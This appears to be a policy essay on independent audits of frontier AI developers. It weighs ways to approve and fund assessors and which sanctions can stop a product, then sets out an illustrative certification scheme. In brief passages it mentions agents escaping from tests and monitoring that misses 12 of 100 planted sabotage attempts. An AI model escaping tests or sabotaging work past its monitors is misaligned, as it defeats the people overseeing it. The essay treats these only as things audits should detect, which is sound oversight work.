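Illinois will probably find people who can check whether a company followed its own rules. It will be much harder to find enough people who can judge whether those rules are adequate and have no stake in the answer.

### Three ways to approve assessors

A government could do the examining itself, as the FAA does with parts of a new airliner. Its staff would not depend on the developer's fees, and they could see secret intelligence about threats. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts or move as fast as the companies. They also worry about one institution both regulating AI and assessing it. The British institute's 100 technical staff are decent evidence that a government can hire and keep enough experts, although the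 institute works with developers by agreement and does not license anything.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American financial auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, whom it could also fine or refer for prosecution. It could check an audit by having another firm repeat it with the same access. A nonprofit could pay more than the civil service, which matters when the people it supervises work in a rich industry. To protect it from capture, Brundage and colleagues would give it several funding sources, put outsiders on its board and let several governments appoint and remove members.

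The PCAOB's recent history shows the risk of letting one government control the body that supervises auditors, since the US government replaced almost the whole board and cut its budget. Involving several governments could reduce that risk, but the US is unlikely to let foreign governments help choose the people who supervise the auditors of American AI companies. A purely national body would be easier to create, but also easier to take over.

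Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a third design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works in this order:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve it.
3. Every developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but may choose which one and may switch.
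4. The regulators write the detailed rules and compete on price and on the quality of their methods.
5. The government monitors the results and revokes the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

This approach spares officials from writing technical rules for a technology that changes every few weeks. California's SB 813 borrows part of the idea by letting applicants propose their own tests, but the state has set no outcome for them to achieve. BSA, a software trade association, still thinks it is premature for one state to create its own framework for verifiers.

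The main objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator and that the others will have to relax their rules or lose business. Credit rating agencies worked in a similar market before the 2008 financial crisis. American regulators had officially recognised the agencies, and the banks that issued bonds chose and paid them. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

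Hadfield and Clark's answer is that the government watches the outcomes. This should work for accidents that happen often, such as collisions involving driverless cars. It works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose the government will tolerate a 0.1% chance per developer per year, and a lax regulator's five clients each run a risk of 1%, ten times the limit. After ten years, the chance that none of them has had a catastrophe is

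0.99^(5 × 10) ≈ 60%

A careful regulator whose clients stayed at the limit would have a clean record about 95% of the time. The government would therefore learn very little from a decade without disaster about which regulator to trust. It would have to look at smaller failures, such as agents escaping from tests, and repeat some of the regulators' checks, which would require the inspectors it had hoped to do without.

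The market for audits is also small, with perhaps ten developers to examine. A body that audits the auditors suits the present situation better, because it can inspect a large share of so few audits and find bad ones without waiting for a disaster.

### Who should pay

Assessment organisations now rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay, but recommend none because there is so little evidence on how well they work. They do want to see progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

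If the developer pays its auditor directly, funding grows with the work and no new institution is needed, but the auditor has a reason to please the client. The Gujarat experiment removed that incentive by paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random. Financial auditors commonly treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist firm whose only clients were four frontier developers would get about 25% of its fees from each, exceeding that threshold. A large accounting firm could easily stay below it, which would give it an advantage unrelated to knowledge of AI.

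A levy on all developers would stop auditors' fees from depending on their findings. The levy can be small. At 0.01% of revenue, a developer with $10 billion in sales would pay $1 million, roughly the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give for a moderately thorough audit, and one with $500 million in sales would pay $50,000. Larger companies would subsidise smaller ones' audits, and may object. Whoever controls the fund can give the auditors too little money, as a legislature can if taxpayers pay instead.

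Insurers are the most interesting candidates, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they care only about losses they would have to cover. Suppose a developer's policy pays out at most $500 million, and an accident would do $20 billion of damage. An audit that cut the yearly chance of that accident from 1% to 0.5% would save the insurer

0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million

a year in expected claims. It would save everyone together 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million. The insurer would have no reason to spend more than $2.5 million on an audit worth 40 times as much. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI systems better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing them.

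Insurers and business customers could therefore sensibly pay for checks on a product's reliability. A levy is a better way to fund checks for catastrophic risks, provided that the companies paying it do not choose the auditors.

### Which powers can stop a product

| Power | What it does to the product | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order to withhold, recall or shut down a model | Stops it | Needs a quick examiner, and a ban on release alone leaves in-house use untouched |
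| Exclusion from public contracts | Stops sales to the government only | Little hold over a company with few public customers |
| Loss of insurance | Raises the cost, unless the law makes cover compulsory | A rich developer can carry its own losses |
| Loss of liability protection | Raises the cost of later lawsuits | Takes effect after the harm |
| Fine | Raises the cost | Usually small beside the revenue |

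For a developer that earns $10 billion a year, the Illinois law's maximum fine of $3 million is less than three hours' revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is about 11 days' revenue. A company might pay either fine to avoid delaying a product by a month, although it would also have to consider the damage to its reputation and the risk of a second fine.

Miles Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that government approval before deployment will "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI", and the pace of releases supports his view. A regulator can still have the power to stop a product without approving each one in advance. The FAA can ground an aircraft years after certifying it, and the European Commission can already withdraw a model from the market.

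Exclusion from public contracts would be easier to introduce, because a government can set conditions on its own purchases. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be a condition of buying AI for uses such as health and defence. They acknowledge that some developers do not sell to governments. Exclusion would have little effect on Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling products.

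Insurance could put pressure on customers as well as developers. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Miles Brundage expects business-interruption insurers to require independent evaluations before covering companies that rely heavily on AI, and he told Fortune that "insurance moves fast". Some insurers are instead trying to exclude harm from AI, which often requires a regulator's approval. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide requests for approval quickly, because businesses that know they are uninsured have a reason to prefer an audited model.

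Offering companies legal protection in exchange for an audit needs the most caution. Brundage and colleagues think the case for it is strongest where a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that the best available safeguards could not have prevented. They write that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing".

### A minimal scheme for one developer

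The scheme below is an illustration, and no government has adopted it. The fictional developer in it has $5 billion in yearly revenue, releases ten models a year and uses other models only in-house.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The whole company, including in-house models, for three dangers: help with major attacks, loss of control over agents, and theft of model weights |
| Standard | A short list of minimum safeguards written by the state, plus the company's own safety framework |
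| Assessor | An accredited team that the oversight body assigns for three years, with AAL-2 access; a second team repeats a fifth of the tests |
| Payment | A levy on all large developers, which the oversight body collects |
| Re-examination | Every year, and after a serious incident, a weakened safeguard, a powerful new tool or a model that scores above the certified range on dangerous abilities |
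| Report | The full text to the regulator and the company's board; a public summary of the findings, the assurance level and what the team did not check |
| Sanction | 60 days to fix a fault, with no new releases in the meantime; an immediate halt to any use, including in-house, if the danger is imminent |
| Appeal | Two weeks to correct errors in the draft, then a ruling by an independent panel within three weeks; an emergency halt stays in force until the ruling |

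The state's list might require that every agent be monitored while it runs and that only named staff be allowed to copy the weights. Without the list, the company could pass by promising little. The three-year assignment lets the team learn how the company works without giving the company any say in whether the team returns.

Suppose that in March the company trains an in-house model that is better at hacking than any model the certificate covers. The company may use it only in an isolated environment until the assessors finish a three-week review. To test the company's monitoring, the assessors plant 100 sabotage attempts, and the monitoring misses 12. The company has 60 days to repair the monitoring and cannot release anything new until it does. It appeals, arguing that the planted attempts were unrealistic, and the panel has the second team run its own test.

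Certification would cost about $2.3 million, or 0.05% of the company's revenue, plus computing. At AVERI's budget of $464,000 per person per year, six people for half a year would cost about $1.4 million, and repeating a fifth of the work would add $0.3 million. If four of the ten releases need a three-week review by six people, that would add $0.6 million. METR's one investigation used $400,000 of computing.

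### Testing the scheme against the objections

Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Few such companies have the $500 million in revenue that triggers the Illinois audit. A company just above that threshold would pay nearly 0.5% of its revenue if the fee were $2.3 million, but under a levy it would pay the same 0.05% as its larger rivals. It could save more if assessors accepted audits it already had, as GovBuddy's text of SB 813 directs California to do where practicable. The revenue threshold would still miss a startup with a dangerous model and few sales. A capability test could cover that startup, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the rule applied to them.

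Box-ticking is a more serious risk. Once a score decides who passes, companies work on the score, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. To counter this, the scheme lets assessors choose their own tests and has a second team repeat some of them, which also shows how often two teams reach the same conclusion. The law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, so developers and their lawyers will want the reports to be as bland as possible. Sending the regulator the full text helps only if it has staff with the time and skill to read it.

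The scheme's greatest weakness is that a certificate could give false reassurance. Financial auditors use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what they promise and the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud. The gap would probably be wider for a frontier AI certificate, since few readers know what a capability test measures. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system can produce different outputs from the same input, so a single successful test does not verify it. The scheme could forbid developers to use the certificate in advertising, and could require its first page to list what was not checked. But most chatbot users would not read that page, just as patients with PIP implants did not read the file behind the CE mark.

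Giving assessors access creates a real risk of leaks. METR traced the theft of its access key to a researcher's home-made application, where a fault had switched off the login. The thief used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before METR noticed. In May, a bug in a public website exposed some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher reported it, and no attacker is known to have used it before then. METR has since hired a head of security. To reduce this risk, assessors could work only on the developer's premises and machines, and each could see only part of the secrets. But a developer could still fairly object that the second team increases the number of people who know them.

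NetChoice predicts that uncertain and expensive audits will push AI development to places with friendlier rules. This is a weak argument against a rule that depends on where a company sells, because moving its headquarters would not exempt it. Leaving Illinois for another country may not help much either, since the EU already has binding rules for frontier models and Vietnam, according to Cooley, requires assessments and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment.

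The argument is stronger for developers that do not need the market. A company that keeps its best models in-house could train them abroad and lose nothing. A foreign developer could publish its weights for anyone to download, and a regulator that refused it a certificate could not get them back. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and Brundage and colleagues know of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.
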